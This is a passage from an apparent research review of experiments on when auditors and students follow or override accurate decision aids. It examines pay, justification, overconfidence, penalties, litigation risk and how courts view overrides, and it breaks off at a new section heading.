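An overall improvement from justification would not show that it helps auditors who have the formula, because an average can combine a gain in one group with a loss in another. In 1990 the prize raised unaided scores by 0.94 and lowered aided scores by 0.34. Someone who pooled the auditors with and without the formula would find an average gain of 0.30 and conclude that incentives improve judgment. Justification raised unaided scores by 0.67, so even if it lowered aided scores as much as the prize did, the pooled effect would still be a gain of about 0.17. A study could correctly report that justification and the aid each improve scores on average, even though people with both did worse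 than people with the aid alone.

The second experiment is compatible with the first but does not confirm its paradox. It supports the less surprising half of the first result, that a duty to explain and a good formula each improve on unaided judgment. Because both experiments share a researcher and a task, they provide little evidence about whether the same thing would happen with fraud risk or going-concern judgments.

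What people have to justify could matter as much as whether they have to justify anything. Hayes describes the 1990 requirement as a duty to justify one's decision, which would apply whether or not the decision agreed with the formula. *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* (2001) compares that requirement with having to justify only disagreements with the aid, and with having to justify nothing. An auditor who must justify every rating in writing may feel that "the formula gave this score" is a weak reason and look for a better one, which can lead to a different rating. If only disagreements need justifying, an auditor who follows the formula has nothing to write.

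## Explanations of why motivated people depart from an accurate aid

Any explanation has to fit two findings. Pay, feedback and a duty to justify answers improved the performance of auditors who worked without a formula, but the prize did not help auditors who had one and may have made them do worse. Students with a formula also did worse when they earned a fixed sum for each right answer, so competition for a prize can't be the only cause.

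Anxiety is the easiest explanation to set aside. *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance* (Bonner and Sprinkle, 2002) describes arousal theory, which holds that pressure improves performance up to a point and then harms it by making people anxious. Camerer and Hogarth give the example of professional basketball players, who make a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. But Ashton's unaided auditors improved when offered the same prize as the aided auditors.

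### Effort that the task cannot use

Camerer and Hogarth borrow from the economics of production, treating mental effort as labour and the skills, rules and tricks a person brings to a task as capital. In their account, effort improves performance only when the person's capital suits the task's requirements. Capital builds up over days or years, so paying people in an experiment of an hour or two mostly leads them to make more use of skills they already have.

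Pay seems to increase effort. Kahneman and Peavler (1969) had people learn pairs of digits and nouns, with 1 or 5 cents at stake for each noun. People's pupils, which widen with mental effort, widened more for the 5-cent nouns, and they remembered 55% of those against 18% of the 1-cent ones. In Libby and Lipe's experiment on internal controls, people who earned 10 cents an item, with a $5 bonus for the best five, worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee. The extra work helped them recall the controls but hardly helped them pick them out of a list.

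A recognition list, like a decision aid, puts the right answers in front of people, so extra effort can add little. This would explain why the prize did not raise the scores of auditors who had a formula. It does not explain a fall in accuracy, because the paid group in Libby and Lipe's experiment did no worse at recognition. For accuracy to fall, people have to use the extra effort to change answers that were already good.

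Camerer and Hogarth say that motivated people depart from an accurate aid when they use "too much capital", meaning too much skill, on a task that needs only a simple calculation from a few cues. This explanation can fit any result. If pay improves performance, people had the right skills, and if pay worsens it, they applied too many. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure skill and task demands before they saw the scores.

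Bonner and Sprinkle distinguish several kinds of effort. People can choose what to work on, work for longer, or concentrate harder, all of which tend to improve performance immediately. They can also look for a better method, which tends to lower performance at first and raise it later. Incentives encourage that search when working longer or harder is not enough to reach the result a person wants. A formula that is right 70% of the time will never reach 80%, however carefully someone applies it, so a person who wants 80% has to look for another method. In the honours task there was no better method to find, so searching could only lower accuracy.

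Having an aid also changes the skill an auditor needs. Awasthi and Pratt's experiment showed that paid effort helped people who already had the skill the task required. An unaided auditor needs to be able to read financial ratios, while an auditor with a good formula needs to recognise when the formula is wrong. Someone can be good at the first and no better than chance at the second.

Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, tested whether pay helps people find a pattern. Participants saw eight cards that differed in shape, size and colour, and had to work out by trial and error which rule sorted them into two groups. In the first experiment, 418 participants could win a $10 bonus. A perfect score gave them a chance of winning that ranged from about 6% to 100%, depending on their condition. Neither this experiment nor the next four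 found any effect of pay on discovering the rule. In a sixth experiment, the rule was on the screen, and participants only had to apply it to 24 cards and say which group had more. Higher stakes made them take much longer and do slightly better.

The misplaced-effort account fits the first five experiments well. A user who tries to beat a formula is trying to discover something it missed, and money doesn't seem to make discovery more likely. The sixth experiment is harder for the account to explain, because people who had a rule and a reason to care applied the rule more carefully. This may be because the card rule was never wrong, while a formula for honours or bond ratings often is. People can put extra effort into following an aid as easily as into second-guessing it, so the account needs something else to explain why they second-guess it.

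Samuels and Whitecotton studied the same question in 2011. Neumann and colleagues cite their study, along with the 1986 and 1990 experiments, for the finding that people with incentives predicted less accurately than people without them when a decision rule was available. Neumann and colleagues attribute this to effort, since people who do not know that the rule is the best strategy will try other strategies and add their own judgment to its predictions. A third result in the same direction makes it less likely that the small losses in accuracy in 1986 and 1990 were due to chance. It does not favour effort over the other explanations, because people could add their own judgment for several reasons.

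### Overconfidence

Overconfidence could explain why incentives lead people away from an accurate aid. Someone who thinks they can beat a formula's 70% accuracy may still use the formula when little depends on the answer, because it saves trouble. When money is at stake, they will rely on their own judgment instead. On this view, pay makes people act more consistently on the mistaken belief that they can outperform the formula.

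The older evidence that overconfidence leads people to depart from aids is correlational. In the second of the 1986 experiments, people took a quiz on the rules of baseball and then guessed which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 seasons. The experimenters told them that always picking the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who scored well on the quiz followed this rule less, got fewer awards right and were more confident about their answers. In Whitecotton (1996), professional financial analysts made a few practice forecasts of company earnings and then said how confident they were. The more confident analysts relied less on a decision aid afterwards. Neither study changed anyone's confidence, so something else about confident people may have made them rely less on the aid.

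Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tried to reduce overconfidence. Participants played new attorneys who had to predict, from five facts about each prospective juror, whether that juror thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. The jurors were real respondents to a national survey. Participants could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which was right for 77% of the people it was built on and 74% of new ones. They judged 120 jurors in a first block and 60 in a second.

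In the first experiment, with 114 students, those given the button clicked it for only 30% to 43% of the jurors in the second block. They got 65% right, compared with 61% or 62% for students without it. Relying only on the best single fact, the juror's attitude to premarital sex, would have got about 70% right. One participant wrote that they had used the equation to check their intuition but went with their gut feeling when the two disagreed.

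After the second block, participants estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. The table compares their estimates with their actual accuracy in those cases. The last column is the estimate minus the overconfidence that Sieck and Arkes report.

| Group | Estimated accuracy when disagreeing with the equation | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no feedback | 61% | 24% |
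| Experiment 1, outcome feedback | 49% | 25% |
| Experiment 2, four groups | 45–49% | 23–30% |
| Experiment 3, no lesson on confidence | 61% | 25% |
| Experiment 3, lesson on confidence | 54% | 20% |

The instructions made clear that when a participant and the equation disagreed, only one could be right. Participants still believed they were right in about half of the disagreements or more, but they were right in about a quarter. The equation was therefore right in 70% to 80% of the disagreements, about the same as its overall accuracy, which means that participants had no ability to spot its errors. With 74% accuracy and disagreement on 20% of jurors, the override formula from earlier gives a score of about 64%, close to the 65% participants got.

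Many of these departures were unwitting, since participants often answered without looking at the equation. They still count as overrides by the definition used here, but the remedy differs. Just seeing the output could help people who never look at it, whereas those who look and disagree need a reason to trust the aid.

Overconfidence was hard to reduce. Learning the right answer for every juror in the first block did not lower people's confidence in the second or make them use the equation more. In the second experiment, 148 students and university employees earned a flat $10. Showing them a graph of their confidence against their accuracy also had no effect. Asking them every 40 jurors whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation made them look at it more often but left their confidence unchanged. Sieck and Arkes suspect that the question merely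 got people used to consulting the equation.

In the third experiment, half of the 75 students saw the graph after the first block and then had to enter from memory their average confidence, their percentage correct and how far they should adjust their confidence. In the second block, these students looked at the equation for 68% of the jurors, compared with 48% for the other students. Their answers also matched the equation more often (87% versus 78%) and were correct more often (68% versus 64%). In a separate check without the equation, the exercise lowered confidence from about 75% to 71% without changing accuracy.

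This is the best causal evidence that overconfidence contributes to overrides, but besides lowering students' confidence, the exercise taught them that they were getting well under 77% right, which they could compare with the equation's accuracy. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which people who could compare their own accuracy with an algorithm's relied on it selectively. The exercise may have worked by letting students compare themselves with the equation rather than by making them more modest in general.

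Sieck and Arkes also wanted to rule out self-image as an explanation. Auditors may feel that rating bonds is their professional duty and that leaving it to an equation would neglect it. If so, showing them that they were overconfident should only make them find another excuse not to use the equation. The students changed their behaviour instead, but they were only pretending to be attorneys, so using the equation posed little threat to their self-image. Dislike of statistics also played some part. In the first experiment, students with a better opinion of statistics looked at the equation more (a correlation of 0.54), though the third experiment found no significant link.

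Nobody in these experiments earned money for accuracy, so they don't show how pay affects an overconfident person. Neumann and colleagues came closer to testing this. Their participants' ratings of how much they used the rule partly fit the hypothesis that pay makes people use it less only if they have not seen the video. On a scale of 1 to 7, those who had seen the video gave an average rating of 5.19 if paid and 4.61 if not, while those who had not seen it gave 3.81 if paid and 4.12 if not (p = 0.029 for the difference in pattern). The participants' actual predictions showed no such pattern (p = 0.247). The researchers suspect that people adjusted their ratings toward what seemed desirable, so the overconfidence explanation of how pay affects use of the rule remains plausible but unproven.

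### Reactions to the aid's errors

People also depart from good strategies because the strategies sometimes fail. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) argued in *Learning From Feedback* that success leads people to keep and refine their strategy, that failure leads them to try another, and that incentives strengthen both tendencies.

In their first experiment, 121 people saw a number on a screen and had to choose a setting between 1 and 1,000. The best setting depended on the number in a way they had to discover. Each choice scored 500 points minus a penalty that grew with the square of the error. A choice that missed by 50 scored 475 points under lenient scoring and −750 under exacting scoring. Half the participants earned one cent per point of their average score over 30 choices if it was above zero, up to $5, and the other half earned nothing for their score.

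The researchers compared the groups on a common measure that ignored the penalties. Pay helped under lenient scoring (359 with pay, 289 without) but not under intermediate scoring (351 against 356) or exacting scoring (301 against 319). The effect of pay differed significantly across the three kinds of scoring (p = 0.02), but the drop under exacting scoring was not significant by itself.

A simple model shows how the effect of pay could reverse. Let *x* be the severity of scoring. Severe scoring is more informative, which helps learning at a diminishing rate, and it is also more discouraging, which harms learning in proportion to *x*. Performance is then proportional to

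*b x*^λ − *c x*, with λ between 0 and 1

Incentives raise *b* to *b*′ and *c* to *c*′. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that pay helps only when

(*b*′ − *b*) / (*c*′ − *c*) > *x*^(1 − λ)

The right-hand side grows with severity, so pay that helps under mild penalties can hurt under heavy ones.

People's choices fit this explanation. Hogarth and colleagues measured inconsistency, the variation in each person's settings that the number on the screen did not explain. In the second round of 30 choices, pay cut inconsistency from 140 to 74 under lenient scoring, while under exacting scoring it was 150 with pay and 137 without. Pay did not significantly change how long people spent, so its effects here did not come from longer work.

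In that second round, only 5% of people under exacting scoring had an average score above zero, so almost nobody in that group could have earned any money. This weakens the comparison, because the experiment may show more about incentives people have no hope of collecting than about incentives that punish errors.

The task had no decision aid, but the idea fits the harm that outcome feedback did in the 1986 study, where students who saw the formula's errors used it less.

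It also suggests a reason for the puzzling Dutch result, though nobody has tested it. The 1986 students got 10 cents or nothing. Neumann and colleagues paid for near misses, and the average error in their experiment, roughly 0.8 of a grade point, still earned 2.5 cents, so following the rule seldom felt like a complete failure. This scoring resembles the lenient condition, in which pay made people stick to a strategy that worked.

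Reactions to errors cannot explain the whole pattern. Ashton's prize group apparently got no feedback, so those auditors never saw the formula fail during the task. They may have doubted it beforehand, but that would be closer to overconfidence than to a reaction to errors.

Feedback can also come from the aid itself. *The paradoxical effects of feedback and reward on decision performance* (Chan, Sutton and Yao, 2009) extended a 1983 study by Ryan, Mims and Koestner, which compared the effects of informational and controlling rewards on intrinsic motivation, the interest people take in a task for its own sake. Chan and colleagues had a computerised aid give its users written feedback and varied whether the reward depended on doing the task or on doing it well. They measured the quality of people's choices and found a different pattern from the 1983 study, but could not explain the difference.

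Lost interest seems a poor explanation for overrides. Some psychologists hold that pay draws attention to the reward and weakens intrinsic motivation, which would lower effort. But a loss of interest should hurt performance at least as much without an aid, and Ashton's unaided auditors improved. A bored user would also find it easiest to copy the formula's answer.

### Playing to win a contest

Departing from an aid can also make sense in a contest, as in the earlier example of one student in the honours task who overrides a single prediction while the other 15 follow the formula. The table extends that example to more overrides and to rivals who also depart, with the same 20 predictions, 70% accuracy for the formula and $5 prize. Its figures are based on the assumptions that nobody can tell the formula's good predictions from its bad ones, that people who depart do so on different predictions,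 and that a random draw breaks ties.

| Predictions overridden | Expected right answers out of 20 | Chance of winning if the other 15 follow the formula | Chance of winning if the other 15 each override one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 6% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 13.6 | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | 13.2 | 12% | 9% |
| 3 | 12.8 | 22% | 7% |

If everyone else follows the formula, a competitor does best by overriding one prediction, which raises expected winnings from 31 cents to $1.50 but lowers the expected score. Overriding an odd number of predictions works better than overriding an even number because it rules out a tie with those who follow the formula. Once everyone overrides one prediction, each competitor again has a 6% chance of winning, with a lower average score. Going back to the formula doesn't help, since someone's override will almost certainly have been right, and the best move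 is now to override two. The contest therefore rewards overriding slightly more predictions than the others do.

This is an inference from the payment rules, not evidence that any competitor reasoned this way. Ashton's data allow a rough test. If the explanation is right, auditors who had the formula and competed for the prize should have lower average scores and a wider spread. Both appeared, although the drop in the average could be chance. The explanation does not predict a wider spread among auditors without the formula, because they had no common score to break away from and their best chance of finishing in the top two was to rate bonds more accurately. Their spread was narrower, which is also consistent with the explanation.

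The assumption that everyone ties is unrealistic, however. According to Sieck and Arkes, Ashton reported in 1991 that only 2 of 91 auditors used a formula consistently when rating bonds. In the 1990 experiment, the scores of auditors with the formula varied even without a prize. If scores followed a bell curve and 51 such auditors competed, an auditor would need nearly 9 correct ratings to finish in the top two, and each would have about a 4% chance. An auditor who moved alone to the lower average and wider spread seen under the prize would have about a 7% chance. Departing from the formula would therefore raise expected winnings from a $100 prize by about $3, a much smaller gain than in the table.

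The wider spread is also weak evidence for this motive, because anything that made auditors override the formula more often would widen it, including trying too hard or trusting themselves too much. The 1986 results show more clearly that people depart from an aid even without a contest. Students who earned 10 cents per right answer had no reason to gamble, but they still got fewer predictions right than unpaid students did.

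### Having to defend the answer

Reliance also fell when Ashton's auditors had to justify their ratings, which pay cannot explain. The usual explanation is accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs and actions to others. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that its effect depends on what people know about their audience and when they learn they will be accountable. People who know their audience's view tend to move toward it. Those who do not know it think harder and more critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. People who have already committed themselves mostly look for reasons to defend what they said.

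Thinking harder helps when errors come from haste, but it can also make judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information, a stronger version of the dilution that Hackenbrack saw among auditors. Ashton's auditors saw only three ratios, so they had little irrelevant information to misuse, but they could examine the formula's score as critically as everything else and persuade themselves to reject it.

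The wish to look competent could also lead people to depart from an accurate aid, without any extra thought. An auditor who copies the formula's rating may get no credit if it proves right. In hiring research by Nolan and colleagues (2016), cited by Neumann and colleagues, decision makers recognised that their peers give them less credit for good hires if a formula combined the information. Neumann and colleagues also cite evidence that people accept a formula more readily when they can design it themselves or adjust its output. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found greater acceptance even when people could adjust the output only slightly. Such people may depart from a formula more because they want a share in the decision than because they doubt it.

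Accountability theory predicts that having to answer to others can increase or reduce reliance on an aid, depending on the audience. Auditors will want to show a judgment of their own if reviewers expect professional judgment, but will find it easier to defend following the aid if reviewers treat it as the standard. Ashton's justification result fits the first case, but it can't confirm the theory because the study didn't vary what the auditors thought their readers wanted. Process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a decision, is one way to vary this.

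Accountability does little to explain how pay affected the students in the 1986 study, because they earned cents from strangers and had no reviewer to impress. They may still have wanted to impress the experimenter or themselves.

### Which explanations survive

The comparison with unaided auditors rules out nerves and lost interest as explanations. Competition may have increased departures from the aid where there was a prize, but it cannot have caused departures among people paid for each answer. Seeing the aid fail explains some of the harm from outcome feedback, but little else. Accountability is the most natural explanation for the effect of requiring people to justify their judgments, though the evidence for that effect comes from one experiment by Ashton.

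Misplaced effort and overconfidence could each explain why people depart from an accurate aid under ordinary pay, but the two are hard to separate because each depends on the other. People have no reason to put effort into second-guessing a formula unless they think they can improve on it. Overconfidence does not explain why pay has an effect unless people act on their beliefs more when the answer matters. The most likely explanation is that confidence determines whether people follow or override the rule, and pay strengthens that tendency. This would explain why teaching people about the rule worked better than paying them, and why pay could push a confident group away from a rule and a doubtful group toward it. Neumann and colleagues suggested that pay could have these opposite effects, but only as speculation, and their experiment did not measure confidence.

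It is also unclear how many of the departures were mistakes from the person's own point of view. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) checked 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour. Only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition for anyone to judge that they had decided badly. The 1986 students knew the formula's accuracy and what a right answer paid, so those paid per answer had no good reason to depart from it. Someone competing for a prize, however, could reasonably choose to lower their accuracy.

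Sieck and Arkes's task would suit the missing experiment because it already records each person's confidence and whether they looked at the equation. A researcher could add pay for each right answer and time every decision. If effort is the cause, paid people should take longer than unpaid people, consult the equation at least as often, and override it after more thought. If overconfidence is the cause, pay should do the most harm to people who start out most confident, and little or no harm after the exercise that lowered confidence in the third experiment.

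## Experiments that put penalties, litigation risk or pressure on auditors

The honours and bond-rating experiments scored all wrong answers the same, but audit mistakes differ greatly in their consequences. An auditor who misses a fraud may end up in court, while one who searches for a fraud that does not exist wastes staff time. Auditors also have to complete some aids whether or not they trust them, and they know that a judge or jury may later examine what they did. Experiments that included these conditions found weaker reliance on aids in some cases and much stronger reliance in others.

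### Penalties for the wrong audit plan

In Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997), *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids in Audit Planning*, 118 auditors judged how likely a client's managers were to be committing fraud and chose an audit plan to match. They then saw the prediction of a computerised checklist that combined warning signs by a fixed rule, and chose a plan again. Only some of the auditors faced penalties for error.

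Because the researchers had each auditor's plan from before and after the prediction, they could separate two kinds of non-reliance that an agreement score combines. Auditors ignore the aid when they keep a first plan that conflicts with its prediction. They shift away from it when, after seeing the prediction, they change to a plan that fits it less well than their first. Overconfidence can easily explain ignoring the aid, but it is a poor explanation for shifting away, because people who trust their own judgment have no reason to abandon a plan that the aid has just confirmed.

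Hayes reports that auditors intentionally shifted away from the aid when they faced penalties. The only penalties that stopped auditors from ignoring it were a scheme that punished both over-auditing (more work than the client's risk called for) and under-auditing (too little), and a contingent penalty for overriding the aid. Hayes gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Shifting away looks perverse, but unequal error costs can make it sensible. Let *p* be the chance that the client is committing fraud, given the aid's prediction. Let *U* be the penalty for under-auditing a fraudulent client and *O* the penalty for over-auditing an honest one. A standard plan then costs *p* × *U* on average and an extended plan costs (1 − *p*) × *O*, so the extended plan is cheaper when

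*p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*)

The table applies this to a prediction of no fraud that is right 80% of the time, so *p* is 20%. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and the last row assumes the contingent penalty is due only if the aid proves right.

| Penalties | Average cost of following the aid (standard plan) | Average cost of overriding it (extended plan) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | Neither |
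| $100 for under-auditing | $20 | $0 | Override |
| $100 for under-auditing, $20 for over-auditing | $20 | $16 | Override |
| $100 for either | $20 | $80 | Follow |
| $100 for under-auditing, $20 for over-auditing, and $20 more for overriding a correct prediction | $20 | $32 | Follow |

In the second and third rows, even an auditor who fully believes the aid does best by overriding it. The auditor accepts that the client is probably honest but pays for extra work anyway, much as a homeowner who expects no fire buys insurance. The last two rows correspond to the two kinds of scheme that Hayes says worked.

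Unequal penalties change the earlier break-even point. When all errors cost the same, overriding a two-answer aid lowers the expected cost only if the aid is right in less than half of the overridden cases. When they don't, overriding a prediction of no fraud lowers the expected cost if the prediction is right less than *U* / (*O* + *U*) of the time, which is 83% for penalties of $100 for a missed fraud and $20 for needless work. More accurate aids make such overrides harder to justify. If the prediction is right 95% of the time, a missed fraud has to cost more than 19 times as much as needless work. In a real audit it might, since a lawsuit can cost far more than a few extra weeks of testing.

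Fraud is rare, however, so an aid's predictions of no fraud are correct more often than its predictions overall. Suppose 20 clients in 1,000 are committing fraud, and an aid correctly classifies 80% of the fraudulent clients and 80% of the honest ones. It will clear 788 clients, of whom only 4 are fraudulent. Extending their audits is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs more than 196 times as much as a needless extension. The aid will also flag 212 clients, of whom 16 are fraudulent. Extending their audits is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs more than about 12 times as much as a needless extension. Between those two ratios, the auditor should follow every prediction, although more than nine in ten of the warnings are false.

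Unequal costs should therefore lead auditors to depart from the aid in one direction, with those who fear missing a fraud doing more work than it suggests and rarely less. Overconfident auditors should depart in both directions, depending on how they see the client. Hayes does not say which way Boatsman's auditors moved, so his summary does not show whether they were sensibly protecting themselves or relying on their own judgment.

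The direction of the aid's advice might also reconcile two conflicting accounts of the experiment. *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, a separate experiment on auditors' use of aids, cites the first as finding that auditors rely on aids more when audit failure costs more. Hayes reports nearly the opposite. Both could be true if a heavy penalty for missing fraud made auditors more willing to accept warnings and less willing to accept an all-clear.

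Auditors who respond sensibly to the penalties will protect themselves at the firm's expense if the penalties misstate the firm's real costs. A firm that knows its costs could build them into the aid by lowering the fraud score at which the aid recommends more work. An auditor who then added a private safety margin would be counting the same costs twice.

### Working backwards through a formula

The auditors in Boatsman's experiment could openly reject the aid. Auditors at some firms can't, because the completed aid is part of the audit file. They may instead get round it by choosing inputs that produce the answer they want, as auditors seemed to do with a sample-size formula in Kachelmeier and Messier's 1990 experiment.

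The client made small household appliances, and the auditors used nonstatistical sampling, which means that they settled the sample size by judgment instead of calculating it from a stated risk of error. Farewell (2001), in *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors in the Application of Nonstatistical Decision Aids*, describes three of the groups. One chose a sample size by intuition. Another used the formula from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A third rated the client on the factors that the formula uses without knowing how the formula combined them, and the researchers did the arithmetic. In the AICPA's revised version of 1999, the formula is

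Sample size = (book value ÷ tolerable misstatement) × assurance factor

Book value is the amount at which the company records the inventory. Tolerable misstatement is the largest error in that account that would not make the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. The auditor finds the assurance factor in a table by choosing one of four verbal labels for the risk that the company's own controls will miss an error, and one of four for reliance on other audit tests. The factors run from 1.0 to 3.0, so these two choices can triple the sample.

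If the auditors with the formula had simply applied it, their samples should have been about as large as those calculated from the third group's ratings, because both groups rated the same client. Instead, their samples were significantly smaller, though still larger than those chosen by intuition. Kachelmeier and Messier inferred from this gap that the auditors had changed their ratings to get a smaller sample size from the formula.

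In Farewell's example, where the risk is "slightly below maximum", changing only the reliance on other tests from "substantial" to "moderate" raises the sample from 36 items to 47. (The table's own factors, 1.6 and 2.0, imply about 45.) Either label might be defensible, so a reviewer who saw only the finished form would have little reason to question the choice.

The AICPA later cut the assurance factors, which had run from 1.5 to 6, and added an optional worksheet for setting tolerable misstatement. *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance* (Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen, 2001) tested the revised guidance on 149 experienced auditors. It produced significantly smaller samples than the old guidance, and these no longer exceeded the samples that auditors chose by intuition. Auditors still worked backwards, even with the worksheet,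 which made their samples much more alike and slightly larger. That makes sense, because the worksheet turns one input into a routine calculation but leaves the assurance factor to judgment.

Both experiments compared one group's samples with another's, so neither directly observed auditors changing their inputs after seeing the sample size. Auditors who could see the factors might instead have picked lower ones from the start. Farewell therefore had auditors from one international firm do the same case on a computer that recorded every change. Of the 110 auditors with usable data, about 30% revised their inputs after seeing the sample size. The share was about the same for the AICPA's formula as for the firm's own, but only 24 auditors used the AICPA's formula, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The 30% may also be too low, because auditors could work out the sample size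 in their heads before entering anything.

Auditors who have tested more of a company's controls should need a smaller sample, but Farewell found that working backwards removed this relationship. Her study is therefore the best evidence that working backwards does harm. It cannot show that the original samples were right, because the task has no correct answer. Some auditors may also have been correcting a rating they had chosen carelessly.

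Pressure that the experiments did not vary may encourage auditors to change their ratings instead of openly overriding the aid. Farewell mentions that Grant Thornton, a large audit firm, required a memo from any auditor who departed from the aid's sample size by 10 or more, which makes openly overriding the aid more work than changing a rating. She also cites a 1995 study by Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson that found a similar effect in tax work.

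### Litigation risk and time pressure

Other experiments found that pressure increased reliance. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008), 118 audit practitioners relied more on the aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high, and also when the client's internal controls were weak. When both were true, they became more aware of how their decision would look in court and relied on the aid even more, although they had less confidence in their judgments.

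The extra reliance may not have been an improvement. *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a seminar abstract of the same study, reports that the researchers deliberately made the aid's recommendation unrealistic, and that the auditors who faced both risks still appeared to defer to it. The auditors who relied on it most believed that doing so would help them defend themselves in court. They seem to have followed the aid for legal protection while doubting that their answer was right. This is inappropriate reliance by the definition used here, but it would count as a success in an agreement score.

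*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* tested 203 senior auditors and 32 managers from two of the four largest firms and found larger effects. The participants estimated how much of a manufacturer's outstanding customer debt would never be paid and proposed a correction to the company's figure. They then saw a recommendation from an aid that they were told was right 8 times out of 10, and proposed a correction again. The researchers measured how far each auditor moved toward the aid's figure, where 0% means no movement and 100% means adopting it.

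The experiment gave auditors either a tight or a generous time limit, based on how long other auditors had needed. They read the client's financial ratios and the ages of its unpaid bills in either paragraphs (the complex version) or tables (the simple version). They also read that a wrong judgment carried either a high risk of a costly lawsuit or a fraction of that risk.

| Time and task | Low litigation risk | High litigation risk |
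|---|---|---|
| Generous time, simple task | 8% | 34% |
| Generous time, complex task | 22% | 55% |
| Tight time, simple task | 47% | 81% |
| Tight time, complex task | 69% | 92% |

Time pressure raised reliance on the aid the most, from 31% to 73% on average. Litigation risk raised it from 37% to 66%, and complexity from 43% to 60%. Brown and Jones had found that students relied less on an aid when the task was more complex, but in their study the choice itself was more complex. This experiment made the presentation of the data more complex, which made the auditors' own analysis harder without making the aid's output harder to use.

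These effects are very large for a change of wording and a time limit, and each auditor judged only one client. The effect of litigation risk also has a simpler possible explanation. Auditors who fear a lawsuit will want the company to admit to more bad debt, so if the aid recommended a larger correction than they had first proposed, that fear would have moved them toward its figure whatever they thought of the aid. An experiment could test this by having the aid recommend more caution for some clients and less for others. Auditors who wanted the aid's protection would follow it in both cases, while those who feared missing a problem would follow it only when it recommended more caution.

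The study also measured how much auditors relied on the aid but not how accurate their judgments were, so it cannot show whether moving toward the aid's figure in one case brought them closer to the truth. If the aid is right 80% of the time and auditors cannot tell when, moving almost all the way to its figure may be wise.

### Client size and a colleague's example

Milder forms of pressure had little effect in Hayes's own experiment. At a training session, he gave two cases to senior auditors from one firm, 132 of whom provided usable data. A checklist for assessing fraud risk was mandatory in the first case and optional in the second. Each auditor had either a large client (3,500 hours of audit work for the second case) or a small one (500 hours). To create pressure to conform, Hayes also told some of them that the previous year's senior had used the aid and had since become a manager.

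When Hayes controlled for how useful auditors thought the aid was, neither client size (p = 0.49) nor the colleague's example (p = 0.46) predicted whether they intended to use it. When he left usefulness out, auditors were more inclined to use the aid for small clients, the opposite of what he had expected, but that model was not significant overall. He suggested that small clients may seem riskier because their accounting staff have less experience.

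These null results are weak evidence that such pressures don't matter. Only 61% of the auditors correctly recalled their client's size afterwards, and only 70% correctly recalled the case information about the previous senior. Also, about 90% used the aid in the second case, so pressure could not have increased use much.

Confidence did not predict the intention to use the aid either (p = 0.78), which seems to count against overconfidence as an explanation for overrides. Hayes suggests that auditors may differ from the students and analysts in earlier studies because their decisions have more serious consequences. Some of his questions asked about confidence in general, but dropping them did not change the result. However, the experiment recorded only how sure auditors felt and could not measure overconfidence, which is the gap between how sure people feel and how often they are right.

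Perceived usefulness did predict intention to use the aid, with a correlation of 0.89. A correlation this high suggests that the two sets of questions measured nearly the same attitude, so it is weak evidence about what makes auditors use an aid. Perceived usefulness was also related to how closely the auditors' final assessments matched the aid's score, but it explained only about 9% of the variation. The auditors had ticked the warning signs themselves, so some of the agreement could also have come from choosing signs to fit an assessment they had already reached.

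Auditors who adjusted this checklist's result may have had good reason to. The checklist gave each of 14 warning signs a weight from 1 to 3, and auditors added up the weights of the signs they found and multiplied the total by 5 to get a percentage. A client with every warning sign would score 155%, so the result can't be a literal probability of fraud.

### How jurors and judges treat an override

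The auditors who expected an aid to protect them in court were partly right. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) asked real jurors to assess a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors assigned more responsibility to an auditor who had overridden it than to one who had not used it, and less to one who had followed it, even though its recommendation had turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, the auditor's choice made almost no difference to their judgments.

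In Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures on judges' liability judgments*, American judges read about an audit that had failed to find an error in the accounts. Some of the auditors in the case had used an aid for analytical procedures, which are checks on whether the figures look plausible. Judges held auditors who had used the aid fully no less liable than those who had not used it, and held those who had used it incompletely more liable. The researchers had expected judges to treat a firm's own aid as a sign of what auditors normally do, which would explain why incomplete use counted against them.

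The size of a departure may also matter. *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* cites Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) for the claim that judges and juries assign more liability the further an auditor departs from an aid, and may see close adherence as a sign of diligence.

Auditors who know how courts behave have a reason to follow a reliable aid even when they suspect it is wrong. They also have a reason not to open an aid they expect to disagree with, because jurors and judges were harder on auditors who used an aid and departed from it than on those who never used it. Both incentives work against a firm that wants its staff to consult the aid and think about what it recommends.

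Courts also see a biased sample of overrides. An auditor who overrides a prediction of no fraud, does extra work and finds a fraud is unlikely to be sued for departing from the aid. The overrides that reach a jury are the ones that came before a failure, and they look like negligence even if the auditor's overrides have prevented more failures than they have caused. The jurors in the experiment judged one case and had no way to know the auditor's record.

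### Why pressures push in different directions

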